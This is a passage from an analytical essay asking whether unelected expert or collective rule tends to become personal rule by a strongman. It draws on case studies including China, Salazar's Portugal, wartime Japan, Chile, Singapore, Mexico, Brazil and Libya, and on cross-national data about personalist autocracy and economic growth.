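Many of the limits were also easy to change. Shirk describes how Jiang set a retirement age of 70 in 1997 to get rid of a rival, Qiao Shi, and exempted himself although he was 71. Five years later the party lowered the age to 68, which removed another popular politician. Czin notes that the party generally wrote down its least important rules and left the most important ones to custom. The presidential term limit, whose removal made headlines, applied only to the weakest of Xi's three main offices. No written rule had ever limited how long a leader could head the party or the army.

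No one could enforce the customs, either. The Central Committee formally elects the general secretary, but its members owe their jobs to him and his closest colleagues. Shirk compares them to the cardinals who elect a pope. Popes appoint cardinals too, but cardinals keep their votes until they are 80, while a committee member can lose his job and his vote whenever the leadership turns on him. The committee met only seven times in the five years before Shirk wrote. The courts and the legislature couldn't step in, because Deng had ruled out separation of powers.

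Fewsmith goes further and denies that China's top leadership ever had real institutions. He argues that a new general secretary faces about 25 colleagues, some of them unfriendly, and so has good reason to put allies in charge of personnel, propaganda, the police and the army. In his account, each leader after Deng tried to do this. Hu looked like a modest chairman largely because Jiang had already put his own allies in place. Jiang expanded the Standing Committee from seven members to nine to make room for them, and he kept the top military job for two years after Hu became general secretary. In ten years as leader, Hu was never able to appoint his own followers as the army's vice-chairmen. Even the smooth handover of 2002 followed from Deng's personal decision, ten years earlier, that Hu should succeed Jiang.

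The two accounts have different consequences for the drift argument. If Shirk is right that China had over thirty years of institutionalised collective leadership, then a working system collapsed into personal rule. If Fewsmith is right, there was much less of a system to collapse, and the Hu years were a stalemate between a leader and his predecessor. Fewsmith seems closer to the truth about the top job, since a retirement rule that Jiang could apply to his rivals and not to himself did little to constrain him. But the customs had some force, because Jiang wanted a different successor and still gave way to Hu.

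A hypothesis from 2023 is based on Xi's supporters rather than the rules. It tries to explain how Xi gained power so quickly when his own faction was weak in 2012, and why leaders who had profited from the old system would give him the power to attack it. According to the hypothesis, party reformers who wanted markets and some political change had a long struggle with conservatives who wanted public ownership and tight party control. The reformers backed Xi at first, which would explain why his early programme promised markets a "decisive" role. The conservatives then won in about 2015 and made him their strongman.

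On this view, Xi's power came from a coalition that wanted a hard turn to the left, and the turn could outlast him. The evidence comes mostly from comparing slogans and doctrines in party documents. Such comparisons are a reasonable way to find disputes in a secretive party, but they can't show who had power over whom. They also leave open whether Xi joined the winning side or had always belonged to it. The purges of the 2020s are another problem for this view, because they have reached people Xi promoted. A coalition that could still constrain him would presumably have protected some of its members.

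### Was it ever government by experts?

A sceptic can reply that none of this concerns technocracy. China's Communist Party is a Leninist party, a disciplined hierarchy that allows no rival centre of power, and Fewsmith blames that kind of organisation for Xi's rise. In *Terminal Authority*, Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues (2025) explain that such parties exist to mobilise people for tasks, so it helps to have one person set the goals. Engineering degrees play almost no part in these explanations. Stalin and Mao became personal rulers of Leninist parties without a generation of engineers around them. Deng didn't choose Hu Jintao for his engineering expertise, and by 2012 only two of the seven members of the Standing Committee had trained as engineers.

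The sceptic is largely right. China gives no reason to think that expertise causes personal rule, since a party of lawyers with the same rules would probably have come under personal rule too. But this reply does little for those who admire Chinese meritocracy, as Bell does. If the party promoted people on merit well enough to serve as a model, the model failed to stop one leader from escaping his colleagues' control. China supports the narrower claim that promoting able, highly trained people does not protect against a strongman.

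Gueorguiev also objects that a more powerful leader need not mean a weaker party. Under Xi, the party has taken back a good deal of power from the cabinet, and Xi gained many of his powers through the party's existing practices. Personal rule therefore does not always weaken the party, but a party can have great power over everyone else and still be unable to remove its leader.

### China in 2026

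Experts returned to the top leadership under Xi. The Politburo formed in 2022 included Ma Xingrui, an aerospace engineer from the space programme, and Chen Jining, an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London who had been president of Tsinghua University. Xi already dominated the leadership when they joined it, so their careers are evidence of what happens to experts who work for a strongman, not of government by experts turning into strongman rule.

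The party expelled Ma in July 2026, officially for taking bribes and letting relatives profit from his position. Pathak (2026), in *Ma Xingrui's fall and the crises of CCP governance*, argues that such purges teach officials to show loyalty and avoid bold projects. In November the authorities announced an investigation of Chen, by then the party chief of Shanghai. He was the fourth of the Politburo's 24 members to face investigation since 2025 (The Straits Times, *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports*, 2026). The four include Zhang Youxia, the general whom Xi had kept past the usual retirement age. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *China investigates Politburo member and Shanghai party chief Chen Jining* (2026) called the pattern "unprecedented".

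The official announcement, Xinhua's *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), is two sentences long and mentions only suspected violations of discipline and law. Bishop (2026) wrote in *Another Politburo member goes down*, "We have no idea what got him in trouble." Anyone who says that Xi found Chen too able or too popular is guessing. The charges against Ma may be true, but that would not show that Xi's power has limits, because where corruption is common, whoever decides which officials to investigate can remove almost anybody.

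Some observers had regarded Chen as a possible successor. *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum* (Yang, 2026) explains that it is dangerous for a dictator either to neglect the succession or to have an identifiable heir. The next party congress is due in autumn 2027, when Xi will be 74. *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín* (14ymedio, 2026) reports that he has no heir in place, and *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (Pak, 2026) says he is widely expected to seek a fourth term.

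The Central Committee still meets. People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) records that 162 of the 205 full members elected in 2022 attended in October. According to the communique, the party can escape the historical cycle of rise and fall through "self-reform" and the people's oversight of the government. Neither gives anyone outside the party the power to remove its leader.

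Ajirotutu and colleagues judged in mid-2025 that Xi still dominated the system but relied heavily on Zhang Youxia. Zhang has since fallen and Xi has not, which suggests that Xi could manage without him. They also write that the party has never permanently brought down a supreme leader, which is true only if we leave out Hua Guofeng, Mao's chosen heir, whom Deng pushed aside within about five years. Xi looks very close to being a personal ruler, but unless his colleagues try to remove him, outsiders can't be sure that they couldn't.

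### Salazar and the Portuguese budget

In Portugal an expert became the strongman himself. Army officers overthrew an unstable republic in May 1926 and soon ran short of money, so they turned to António de Oliveira Salazar, a professor of economics at the University of Coimbra. He spent a few days as finance minister in 1926, then returned to Coimbra because the officers wouldn't give him the authority he wanted. When they asked again in April 1928, he agreed on condition that no ministry could spend money without his approval.

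This seemingly technical condition gave him a veto over the whole government, since the other ministers could do little without money. He produced a budget surplus in his first year, which made him hard to replace. In 1932 he became prime minister. The next year he introduced a new constitution through a referendum in which the authorities counted abstentions as votes in favour. From 1936 to 1940 he was also finance, war and foreign minister.

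Portugal's constitution let the president dismiss Salazar, the prime minister. General Óscar Carmona, who was president until 1951, never did. In 1958 an opposition candidate for president, Humberto Delgado, promised to sack Salazar if he won. Delgado lost a rigged election, and the government then stopped letting the public elect the president. In 1961 the defence minister tried to persuade the president to dismiss Salazar, but the president sided with Salazar, who sacked the minister. The president replaced Salazar only in 1968, after a brain haemorrhage left Salazar unable to govern.

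Salazar's career shows that an expert who starts with no troops can turn control of one technical task into control of a state. It illustrates Blinder's rule that delegated power must be retrievable. In 1928 the officers could still have dismissed Salazar, but only by giving up the balanced budget they had hired him to deliver, and doing so became harder every year.

Still, Salazar did not emerge from a council of experts. The officers had ended electoral accountability before they hired him, and his government became personal partly because they wanted someone else to do a difficult job. Portugal illustrates the drift argument's mechanism well, but it is weak evidence of how nine experts who started as equals would behave.

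### Japan's planners

In 1932 naval officers murdered Japan's prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, and the country stopped having cabinets led by political parties. Over the next few years, officials who called for a planned economy, whom historians call the reform bureaucrats, gained influence. One of them, Kishi Nobusuke, went to Manchuria, which the Japanese army had seized, and directed its industrial development under few legal constraints, using a great deal of forced Chinese labour. In Tokyo the government created a Cabinet Planning Board in 1937, and a 1938 law allowed the government to control wages, prices and materials by decree.

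No single dictator emerged in Japan, where eleven men served as prime minister between May 1932 and August 1945. The main reason was the constitution of 1889, under which every minister answered separately to the emperor. A prime minister couldn't dismiss a colleague who refused to resign, and the army and navy could advise the emperor directly on military operations.

General Tojo Hideki came closest to personal rule. By early 1944 he was prime minister, army minister and chief of the army's general staff. When American forces captured the island of Saipan that July, he tried to save his government by reshuffling it. Kishi, one of the planners and by then a minister under Tojo, refused to resign, which helped to bring down the whole cabinet.

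Japan is an imperfect counterexample because its planners never fully governed. Big companies fought the planners' proposal to take control of firms away from shareholders, and in 1941 the police arrested several Planning Board officials as suspected communists. The army had more power than either the planners or the companies. Personal rule did not develop because soldiers, courtiers, businessmen and bureaucrats could block one another, and none of them owed their position to the prime minister.

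Japan avoided a strongman but was still very badly governed. The division of power that kept any one man from ruling also made it hard for anyone to stop army officers from expanding the war in China. Japan's leaders then all agreed, over a long series of meetings, to go to war with the United States.

### Rulers who hired experts

Chile's economists are the best-known example of experts who gained power after a strongman did. The commanders of the army, navy, air force and police seized power together in September 1973. They first discussed rotating the leadership, but Pinochet commanded the army, the largest service, and had become president by the end of 1974. A group of economists, many of whom had studied at the University of Chicago, had already written a plan for the economy. They took control of economic policy in 1975, when inflation was still above 300 per cent.

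Chile's free-market economists had no troops and no party, so they needed Pinochet to overrule the officers who preferred state-owned industry. In 1978, Pinochet and the other two commanders removed Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander and the junta's strongest critic of both Pinochet and the economists. But Pinochet kept the economists only while they were useful to him. He dismissed the finance minister, Sergio de Castro, when the economy collapsed in 1982, and appointed another free-market economist, Hernán Büchi, three years later.

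Chile offers some support for the claim that juntas shrink to one ruler, since Pinochet rose above the three other commanders. The experts had almost nothing to do with his rise. He never fully controlled the other commanders, who kept the power to make laws and could block the ones he proposed. In 1988 Pinochet asked voters for eight more years, and 56 per cent refused. The air force commander publicly admitted the defeat that night, and the junta turned down Pinochet's request for emergency powers.

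Suharto, the general who took power in Indonesia in the mid-1960s, also left much of economic policy to economists, several of whom had studied at Berkeley. Rulers like these can make government by experts look more dangerous than it is, if people forget that the ruler hired the experts. These cases also suggest that experts who hope to restrain a dictator from the inside may keep him in power longer by improving the economy.

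### Singapore's ruling party

People who admire government by experts often point to Singapore. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and recruits ministers from top students, senior civil servants and army officers. Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister for 31 years before handing over to Goh Chok Tong in 1990. Lee's son Lee Hsien Loong followed in 2004, and Lawrence Wong in 2024.

The party's internal rules look no stronger than China's. Its leaders select the members who can vote for the leadership, much as China's leaders appoint the officials who elect them. Yet colleagues have had a real say in the succession. Goh was not Lee Kuan Yew's first choice, but the younger ministers preferred him. In 2022, 15 of the 19 people the party consulted named Wong as their choice.

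Voters may have been the more important limit. Singapore holds regular elections and counts the votes honestly, although the government has sued opponents for defamation, tightly controlled the press and written electoral rules that favour large parties. The ruling party won about 60 per cent of the vote in 2011, its worst result since independence, and within days Lee Kuan Yew and Goh left the cabinet. In 2025 the party won almost 66 per cent, and the opposition won 10 of the 97 elected seats.

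Singapore therefore can't show that experts will share power without elections. It may show that somewhat unfair elections are enough to keep a ruling party careful, but one small city with an unusually able founder is weak evidence even for that. Lee also stayed in the cabinet for 21 years after he stepped down as prime minister, so his successors had less freedom than their dates in office suggest.

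### Mexico's single terms

Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, under this and earlier names. It allowed opposition parties and held elections on schedule, but it controlled the results so that its candidate always won. The president dominated Congress, the courts and the party. He also chose the party's next candidate, and therefore his successor, but he had to leave office when his term ended.

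Mexico's ban on presidential re-election had a violent history. Porfirio Díaz ruled for most of the period from 1876 to 1911, and the revolution against him began with a demand to ban re-election. In the 1920s Álvaro Obregón had the constitution changed so that he could return to the presidency. He won the 1928 election, but an assassin killed him before he took office. Plutarco Elías Calles, the outgoing president, founded the ruling party the next year and controlled three weak presidents from behind the scenes. Mexico banned re-election completely in 1933, and President Lázaro Cárdenas exiled Calles to the United States in 1936.

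From 1934 to 2000, eleven Mexican presidents each served exactly six years. The single-term limit lasted partly because many people had an interest in defending it. An ambitious minister could tolerate a very powerful president if he knew the job would be vacant soon. When supporters of President Miguel Alemán suggested around 1950 that he stay longer, former presidents and other politicians in the party opposed the idea, and he left at the end of his term.

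Mexico's written term limit applied to the office that held the power, while China's applied to the presidency and left the party and army posts without one. Mexico also dealt with interference by retired leaders, which weakened Hu in China, by forcing Calles out of the country.

Economists and administrators with foreign degrees did not run Mexico's government until about 1982. The last two PRI presidents of the century had doctorates from Harvard and Yale, and they kept to the six-year presidential limit they inherited. The PRI's record therefore shows that an undemocratic party can prevent personal rule for generations, but for most of that time it was restraining politicians rather than experts.

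### Brazil's generals

Brazil's army overthrew an elected president in 1964 and governed until 1985. Economists such as Roberto Campos and Antônio Delfim Netto strongly influenced policy, but five generals held the presidency in turn. None sought a second term, although the first, Humberto Castelo Branco, accepted an extra year.

The army was the main limit on each president. Its senior officers had a say in who came next, and they didn't want one general to keep the presidency indefinitely. Castelo Branco also introduced a rule that no one could serve as an active general for more than twelve years, which made it harder for any officer to build a personal following. When President Artur da Costa e Silva had a stroke in 1969, the commanders stopped the civilian vice-president from taking over and consulted other generals before choosing a successor.

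Eight years later President Ernesto Geisel dismissed his army minister, Sylvio Frota, who was trying to succeed him against his wishes. Most commanders backed Geisel. The episode shows that a president still had considerable power over the succession, but Geisel used it to pass the office to someone else and left on time.

Brazil's military government was repressive even though it rotated its presidents. The army held the presidents in check, but nobody restrained the army itself. The government closed Congress in 1968, censored the press and tortured prisoners. A national truth commission later identified 434 people whom it had killed or made disappear.

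### What seven cases can prove

| Case | What came first | What limited the leader | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Collective leadership with many engineers | Customs that nobody could enforce | Close to personal rule under Xi |
| Portugal | Military government that hired an economist | A president who could dismiss him but rarely wanted to | Personal rule by Salazar |
| Japan | Bureaucrats sharing power with the army | Ministers and services that the prime minister didn't control | No single dictator |
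| Chile | Four-man junta, with economists later | Fellow commanders, partly | Pinochet dominant but not unlimited |
| Singapore | Elected party that recruited experts | Colleagues and imperfect elections | Four prime ministers since 1959 |
| Mexico | Party politicians, with experts later | A single six-year term | Regular turnover until 2000 |
| Brazil | Army that employed economists | Fixed terms and fellow generals | Five presidents in 21 years |

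Mexico and Brazil show that unelected government doesn't always end in one-person rule, but these two exceptions can't rule out a tendency toward it.

China and Portugal can't establish a tendency either. If 40 countries had a collective leadership without fair elections and 10 of them ended up under a strongman, a critic could accurately describe five of the 10 in detail and convince readers that collective leadership usually fails. A defender could use five of the other 30 to convince them that it rarely does. To estimate how common the change is, researchers have to define the starting group before looking at what happened to it, and then count every case.

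The results also depend on when someone counts the cases. In 2010, China would have looked like Mexico, with powerful leaders who left on schedule. Mexico's and Brazil's authoritarian governments are over, so we know that neither ended in personal rule, but China's collective leadership had only looked secure because it had not yet been tested. Someone who believes that government by experts drifts toward strongman rule can always say that a surviving council needs more time, so the argument can't be refuted unless they name a period in advance.

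The cases are more useful for suggesting what protects a government from a strongman. In Mexico, Brazil and Japan, the limits applied to offices with real power, and people who did not depend entirely on the leader had reasons to defend those limits. In China, the officials who were supposed to check the general secretary depended on him for their jobs. This pattern fits the theory well, but the seven countries differ in so many ways that something else could explain it.

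None of the seven cases had a council of experts in charge of the state, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Parties and armies governed in most of them, and the experts served under politicians or generals, except for Salazar, who became sole ruler. Predictions about a council of experts therefore have to rely on governments that only partly resemble one.

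## How often unelected power becomes personal, and what it costs

Political scientists have been counting unelected governments, and the strongmen among them, since the 1990s. They still disagree about who counts as a strongman.

### How to measure a strongman

*New Data Set*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, identifies 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as a set of rules about which group supplies the leaders and who can influence them, so a regime can outlast any one ruler. Iran has had two regimes since 1925, the Shahs' monarchy and the clerics' republic.

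Researchers sorted most regimes by who controls policy, the choice of leader and the security forces. Control may lie with a party, an army, a royal family, or one man and his circle. They call the last kind personalist, and they class some regimes as mixtures. A regime led by a general is military if he answers to other generals and personalist if he answers to nobody. To tell the two apart, coders looked up facts such as who ran the security forces and whether the ruler had killed or jailed other officers.

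Each regime keeps one label for as long as it lasts, so Mao's China and Hu Jintao's China get the same one. Svolik objected in 2012 that such categories make it very hard to say when a party or military dictatorship became a personal one.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz later coded each dictatorship year by year. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, list the eight things they looked for:

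- The leader gives out high office according to personal loyalty.
- He created a new party to support him after taking power.
- He controls appointments to the party's executive committee.
- That committee doesn't exist, or only rubber-stamps his decisions.
- He personally controls the security apparatus.
- He promotes officers loyal to him or his group, or forces other officers to retire.
- He has created a paramilitary force, a presidential guard or a new security service loyal to him.
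- He has imprisoned or killed officers from other groups without a fair trial.

The simplest index would add up the yes answers. But many dictators give jobs to friends and far fewer kill their officers, so a yes to one question may reveal more than a yes to another. The researchers therefore used item response theory, a method that examiners use to mark tests with easy and hard questions. In its standard form,

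chance of a yes = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the leader's personal power that year, which nobody can observe directly, *b* is the level of power at which yes and no are equally likely, and *a* is how sharply the answer separates weak leaders from strong ones. In an invented example with *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, the chance of a yes is 12 per cent for a leader with *θ* = 0, 50 per cent at 1 and 88 per cent at 2. A computer finds the values that best fit all the answers, and the researchers put each leader's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

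The score can change every year, so it can show gradual personalisation and its reversal. Wright found in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* that the score is unrelated to the usual measures of how democratic a country is. A very repressive government can be collective, as the Soviet Union was for much of the period after Stalin.

A council of experts would fit this index badly. If it governed without a party, coders might mark the party committee as missing from the first day, even though eight colleagues kept the chair in check.

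Other researchers have built other measures. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared six of them and found little agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, most pairs scored around 0.2, compared with 0.73 to 0.92 for measures that only separate democracies from autocracies.

Most of the six measures classify Pinochet as a personalist dictator, but they differ on Mao. Both results cast some doubt on the measures, because Mao purged colleagues at will and Pinochet never fully controlled his fellow commanders. Evidently, a leader can count as personalist in these data even when his colleagues can still stop him.

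### How often it happens

The table uses the six measures to show how common personal rule was among unelected governments, mostly between 1960 and 2010. The yearly rates come from Blattman and colleagues' counts of how often countries moved from one kind of government to another. The last column is a rough projection that assumes those rates stay constant.

| Measure | Share of unelected years under personal rule | Institutionalised autocracies turning personal each year | Chance of turning personal within 20 years |
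| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandhi and Sumner's power index | 57% | 3.4% | 43% |
| Geddes and colleagues' fixed labels | 45% | 0.7% | 10% |
| The eight-item index | 49% | 4.8% | 49% |
| Polity's limits on the executive | 36% | 2.1% | 28% |
| V-Dem's legal checks on the executive | 50% | 2.7% | 29% |
| Branches of government with a veto | 75% | 5.2% | 53% |

Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner's index is based on how many posts the ruler holds, whether relatives hold office, and how free he is from his party and army. By their measure, an institutionalised autocracy turned personal in 43 of 1,279 yearly observations and became a democracy in 20. If those rates held for 20 years, about 43 per cent of institutionalised autocracies would turn personal, 20 per cent would become democracies without turning personal first, and the rest would stay as they were.

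The projections run from 10 per cent to 53 per cent, partly because of how the measures work. A fixed label can change only when the whole regime does, so it misses most gradual takeovers. On the eight-item index, Blattman and colleagues count a leader as personal if he scores above the middle of the range of observed scores, so a small step across that line looks like a change of system. That cutoff also means that about half the years had to count as personal.

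By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, personal rule gave way to institutionalised autocracy in 34 of 1,706 yearly observations, or 2 per cent a year, and to democracy in 56.

These figures support a moderate version of the drift argument. Unelected governments often become personal, but any particular one is far from certain to do so within a generation.

### How fast it happens

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda followed 466 dictators. Of these, 373 took at least one of the eight steps, and most started almost immediately. For 139 dictators, the first move against the army was to promote loyal officers, and 84 per cent of them did so in their first year. Another 42 began by taking personal control of the security forces, 81 per cent of them in their first year.

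Later steps took longer. When a purge of officers followed another move, it came about six years later on average. Only seven dictators began with a purge and nothing else, and they lasted less than four years on average. Of the 287 dictators whose first move against the army followed one of the six most common patterns, 196 made no separate move after it.

The average score on the index rises quickly in a leader's first years and more slowly after about 20. This curve makes personalisation look more inevitable than it is, because half of all dictators are gone within five years. Those still in office after 20 years probably lasted in part because they had taken control of the army.

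For the same reason, the 93 dictators who took none of the eight steps are hard to interpret. Leonid Brezhnev lasted 18 years as Soviet leader and Sangoulé Lamizana 14 years in Burkina Faso, but the other 91 averaged only 2.7 years. They may have lost power because they left their colleagues strong, or before they had time to take any of the steps.

Real dictators are less subtle than the chair of the nine specialists and often promote their own officers openly within months. But many had just seized power in a coup and already had armed supporters. A chair whose colleagues chose him because he ran meetings well would start from a much weaker position and might need more time.

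### Has it become more common?

Geddes and colleagues found that the personalist share of dictatorships rose steadily from 1946 to 2010, until it rivalled the one-party share. Democracy Digest's *The new dictators* quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who put the personalist share at 23 per cent in 1988 and 40 per cent when they wrote in about 2016. In Science Norway's *This type of dictator is becoming more common*, the political scientist Carl Henrik Knutsen said in 2025 that the trend was continuing and counted China among the newer examples, but he gave no percentage.

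The personalist share of dictatorships can rise without any new strongmen, so the jump from 23 to 40 per cent doesn't mean that 17 per cent of dictatorships turned from collective to personal rule. Suppose there are 100 dictatorships and 23 are personal. If 40 of the others become democracies, the personal share rises to 38 per cent. Something like this happened at the end of the Cold War, when the number of one-party dictatorships fell by about half and military governments were also disappearing. This can't explain all of the rise, because the personalist share was already growing in the decades before.

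Formal rules do little to protect anyone in a dictatorship. Svolik found that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions (reported in Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik 2016, *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*). Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence.

That weakens the hope that a well-written constitution could restrain an expert council. It isn't direct evidence of personal rule, because generals who overthrow a dictator break the rules but also show that his colleagues could still remove him.

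### Nobody has counted the experts

These figures don't measure how often government by experts turns into strongman rule. Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by whether parties, armies, royal families or strongmen run them, with no category for experts. Their 280 regimes include juntas whose members had little schooling as well as parties that recruited engineers, and the yearly rates average over all of them.

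No study seems to test whether governments with more experts as ministers are more or less likely to become personal. A good one would record ministers' training and experience before a leader starts to gain power, then follow the government for a decade or two. Comparing cabinets afterwards wouldn't work, because strongmen replace experts with friends, and a researcher who found few experts around established dictators might wrongly conclude that experts prevent personal rule.

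Libya's technocrats were too weak to prevent Muammar Gaddafi's personal rule, though they didn't cause it. Gaddafi took power in 1969 with a council of 12 officers, and by 1974 he had given up his administrative duties to write political theory. Some of his colleagues attempted a coup the next year and failed. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, describe how he then purged the council's technocrats, cut it to five members and abolished it in 1977. The army stopped recruiting by professional and technical standards, and men from his tribe moved into sensitive posts.

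So the general rates are only a starting point for guessing what an expert council would do. Nobody knows how much its lack of troops would raise the risk, or how much promotion by examination would lower it.

### Which autocracies grow more slowly?

In 2019 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson published *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. Earlier studies had generally found no reliable difference in growth between democracies and autocracies. Governments tend to fall when the economy is doing badly, so a new democracy may get credit for a recovery that was coming anyway. To address this, the economists controlled for each country's income over the previous four years.

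Many researchers have accepted the result. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024), in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, take it as given and ask which democratic institutions are responsible. Knutsen, in *Playing the long game*, writes more cautiously that there is still no consensus, although the best recent evidence favours democracies on average.

Blattman and colleagues asked whether one kind of autocracy accounts for the difference. They first compared average yearly growth in 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, using Gandhi and Sumner's measure of personal rule. Democracies grew by 2.40 per cent a year, institutionalised autocracies by 2.31 per cent and personal autocracies by 1.37 per cent. The gap between the two kinds of autocracy is nearly one percentage point, and an extra point a year makes a country about 64 per cent richer after 50 years than it would otherwise be.

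Raw averages can mislead, because countries with strongmen may be poor for other reasons. The researchers therefore estimated a model for 1960 to 2010, which in simplified form is

log income = *β*₁*A* + *β*₂*P* + the last four years' log income + a country effect + a year effect.

*A* is 1 for an autocracy and 0 for a democracy, and *P* is 1 only for a personal autocracy. So *β*₁ is the difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies, and *β*₂ is the difference between personal and institutionalised autocracies. The country effect accounts for lasting conditions such as a lack of ports, and the year effect accounts for worldwide events such as an oil crisis.

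With Gandhi and Sumner's measure, institutionalised autocracies had almost exactly the same income as comparable democracies. Income under personal rule was about 1 per cent lower in the first year. Personal autocracies grew 0.98 percentage points a year more slowly than institutionalised ones, close to the raw gap of 0.94.

### How strong is the evidence?

The researchers tried seven combinations of measures and found a statistically clear penalty for personal rule in three. Two of those three used Gandhi and Sumner's index and the other counted branches of government with a veto, so only two of the six measures of personal rule clearly support the result. The researchers found no penalty with the eight-item index, which follows the steps of a takeover most closely.

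Their conclusion is narrower than their paper's title suggests. They tried eight common ways of classifying countries as autocracies, and under five of them autocracies had clearly worse growth than democracies. When they separated the two kinds of autocracy, institutionalised ones never did clearly worse than democracies. Personal ones either did worse than both other groups or didn't clearly differ from either. If autocracy does slow growth, there is good reason to blame personal rule, but these results leave room to doubt that it does.

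The results also do not show that institutionalised autocracies do as well as democracies. The main estimate of the difference is close to zero, but the usual margin of error runs from about 0.6 per cent lower income in the first year to 0.7 per cent higher, so the data are consistent with a modest advantage for either side.

The causal claim assumes that, once the model accounts for past income, nothing else that affects this year's economy is linked to the kind of government. Nobody can fully test this assumption, and it would fail if, for example, businesses saw a power grab coming and stopped investing before it happened. A comparison of official growth figures with the amount of light visible from space at night showed no consistent sign that strongmen report growth differently.

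For government by experts, the definition of personal power matters more than any of this. Blattman and colleagues call power personal when it lies with one individual "or small elite". Nine specialists who governed without a legislature or a party might therefore count as a personal autocracy from the start, especially under the measure based on vetoes. In that case, the evidence is more about what happens when very few people hold power than about what happens if the chair takes over, which is more worrying for a small council.

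*The Political U* (Campos, 2026) instead links the economic damage to hybrid regimes, which lie between democracy and autocracy. In its data on about 170 countries from 1960 to 2024, hybrids have about 20 per cent lower income per person than either democracies or autocracies. Blattman and colleagues also found that the economic penalty for autocracy can shrink or disappear when hybrids no longer count as autocracies, although they argue that personal rule has an effect of its own. If Campos is right, a country that weakened its elections without abolishing them might do worse than one that abolished them, though full autocracies did no better than democracies.

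### Why strongmen might slow growth

Private investment was about 4 per cent lower under personal rule than in institutionalised autocracies, by Gandhi and Sumner's measure, while public investment was no different. Business owners may invest less under a strongman because they fear losing what they build. He can seize a factory more easily than a ruler who answers to a party or legislature to which the owner belongs. Scott Gehlbach, one of the researchers, told the Harris School of Public Policy (2025) that what matters most is "whether a government can make credible commitments".

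Personal rule also raised the chance of a riot in a given year by 9 percentage points. About 25 per cent of all country-years had one. The measure based on vetoes gave different results: fewer children in school, more child deaths and more civil wars. The explanation changes with the measure, which is a little worrying, although a ruler who depends on very few people could plausibly cause all of these problems.

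Personal rule made no clear difference to inflation crises, trade or market reforms. The inflation result is relevant because advocates of expert government often use central banks as their model. Countries under strongmen seem to have lost more from neglected schools and a lack of factories.

### What someone would be betting

Suppose someone is willing to give up elections because experts would make the country richer. Call *p* the chance that the country is under personal rule at any given time. If it grows at the average rate for whichever kind of autocracy it has, its expected growth is

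2.31 × (1 − *p*) + 1.37 × *p* = 2.31 − 0.94*p* per cent a year.

This is an illustration from raw averages, not an estimate of what would happen to any country that abolished elections.

| *p* | Expected growth | Income after 50 years (democracy = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.31% | 96 |
| 0.25 | 2.08% | 85 |
| 0.5 | 1.84% | 76 |
| 0.75 | 1.61% | 68 |
| 1 | 1.37% | 60 |

Democracies averaged 2.40 per cent, so the bet loses slightly even if *p* is zero. The difference of 0.09 points is too small to mean much, but there is no sign of the gain that was supposed to compensate for giving up elections.

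The yearly rates from Gandhi and Sumner's measure give a rough idea of *p*. At those rates, a country that starts as an institutionalised autocracy and never becomes a democracy would spend about a quarter of its first 20 years under personal rule, and about 42 per cent of its first 50. Its average growth would be about 2.07 per cent over 20 years and 1.92 per cent over 50, so the bet looks better over the shorter period.

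An advocate could fairly reply that a council of excellent economists would do better than the average institutionalised autocracy, which might be run by colonels. Suppose the experts add *g* points to growth for as long as they stay in charge, and a strongman who replaces them loses that advantage. To match democracy, they need

*g* = (0.09 + 0.94*p*) / (1 − *p*).

If *p* is 0.42, they have to add about 0.84 points every year they govern, and about 1.8 if it is 0.63, where the yearly rates settle in the very long run. Some governments have managed that for decades, but the advocate would need a reason to expect it in advance.

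The calculation may understate the risk that expert rule becomes personal, because it assumes that the country starts as an institutionalised autocracy. By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, 34 of the 40 democracies in the data that became autocracies went straight to personal rule. The eight-item index puts the figure at only 7 of 39, presumably because new rulers haven't had time to take many of the eight steps. Although most of these democracies didn't end in a planned handover to experts, a country still can't count on getting the kind of autocracy it wanted.

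The calculation is unfair to the experts in that it ignores the risk of democracies falling under personal rule. By Gandhi and Sumner's measure, this happened in 34 of 2,707 yearly observations, or 1.3 per cent a year, compared with 3.4 per cent for institutionalised autocracies. A complete comparison would also subtract something from democracy's 2.40 per cent, though less than for the autocracies.

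Averages also leave out risk. Growth varied much more from year to year and country to country in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. A boom in one autocracy doesn't help a family that loses its savings in another's slump, so many people would want higher average growth in exchange for that risk, but the figures show no higher average for autocracies.

Strongman rule also does harm beyond its effect on growth, some of it when the ruler leaves. Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist leaders were exiled, jailed or killed after losing power, compared with 37 per cent of leaders of one-party dictatorships. A ruler who expects this has a strong reason to hold on to power. Knutsen estimates that when he does go, the whole regime is more likely than not to collapse, because no strong party or other institution is left to take over. Elections don't usually follow, and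 Geddes and colleagues found that countries are less likely to become democracies after a personalist dictator falls than after other dictatorships end.

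## Whether elections keep strongmen out

Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Nayib Bukele in El Salvador all won power in elections. In *The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), the political scientists Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright argue that most new autocracies this century arose when elected leaders dismantled democracy. It therefore seems odd to recommend elections as protection against strongmen.

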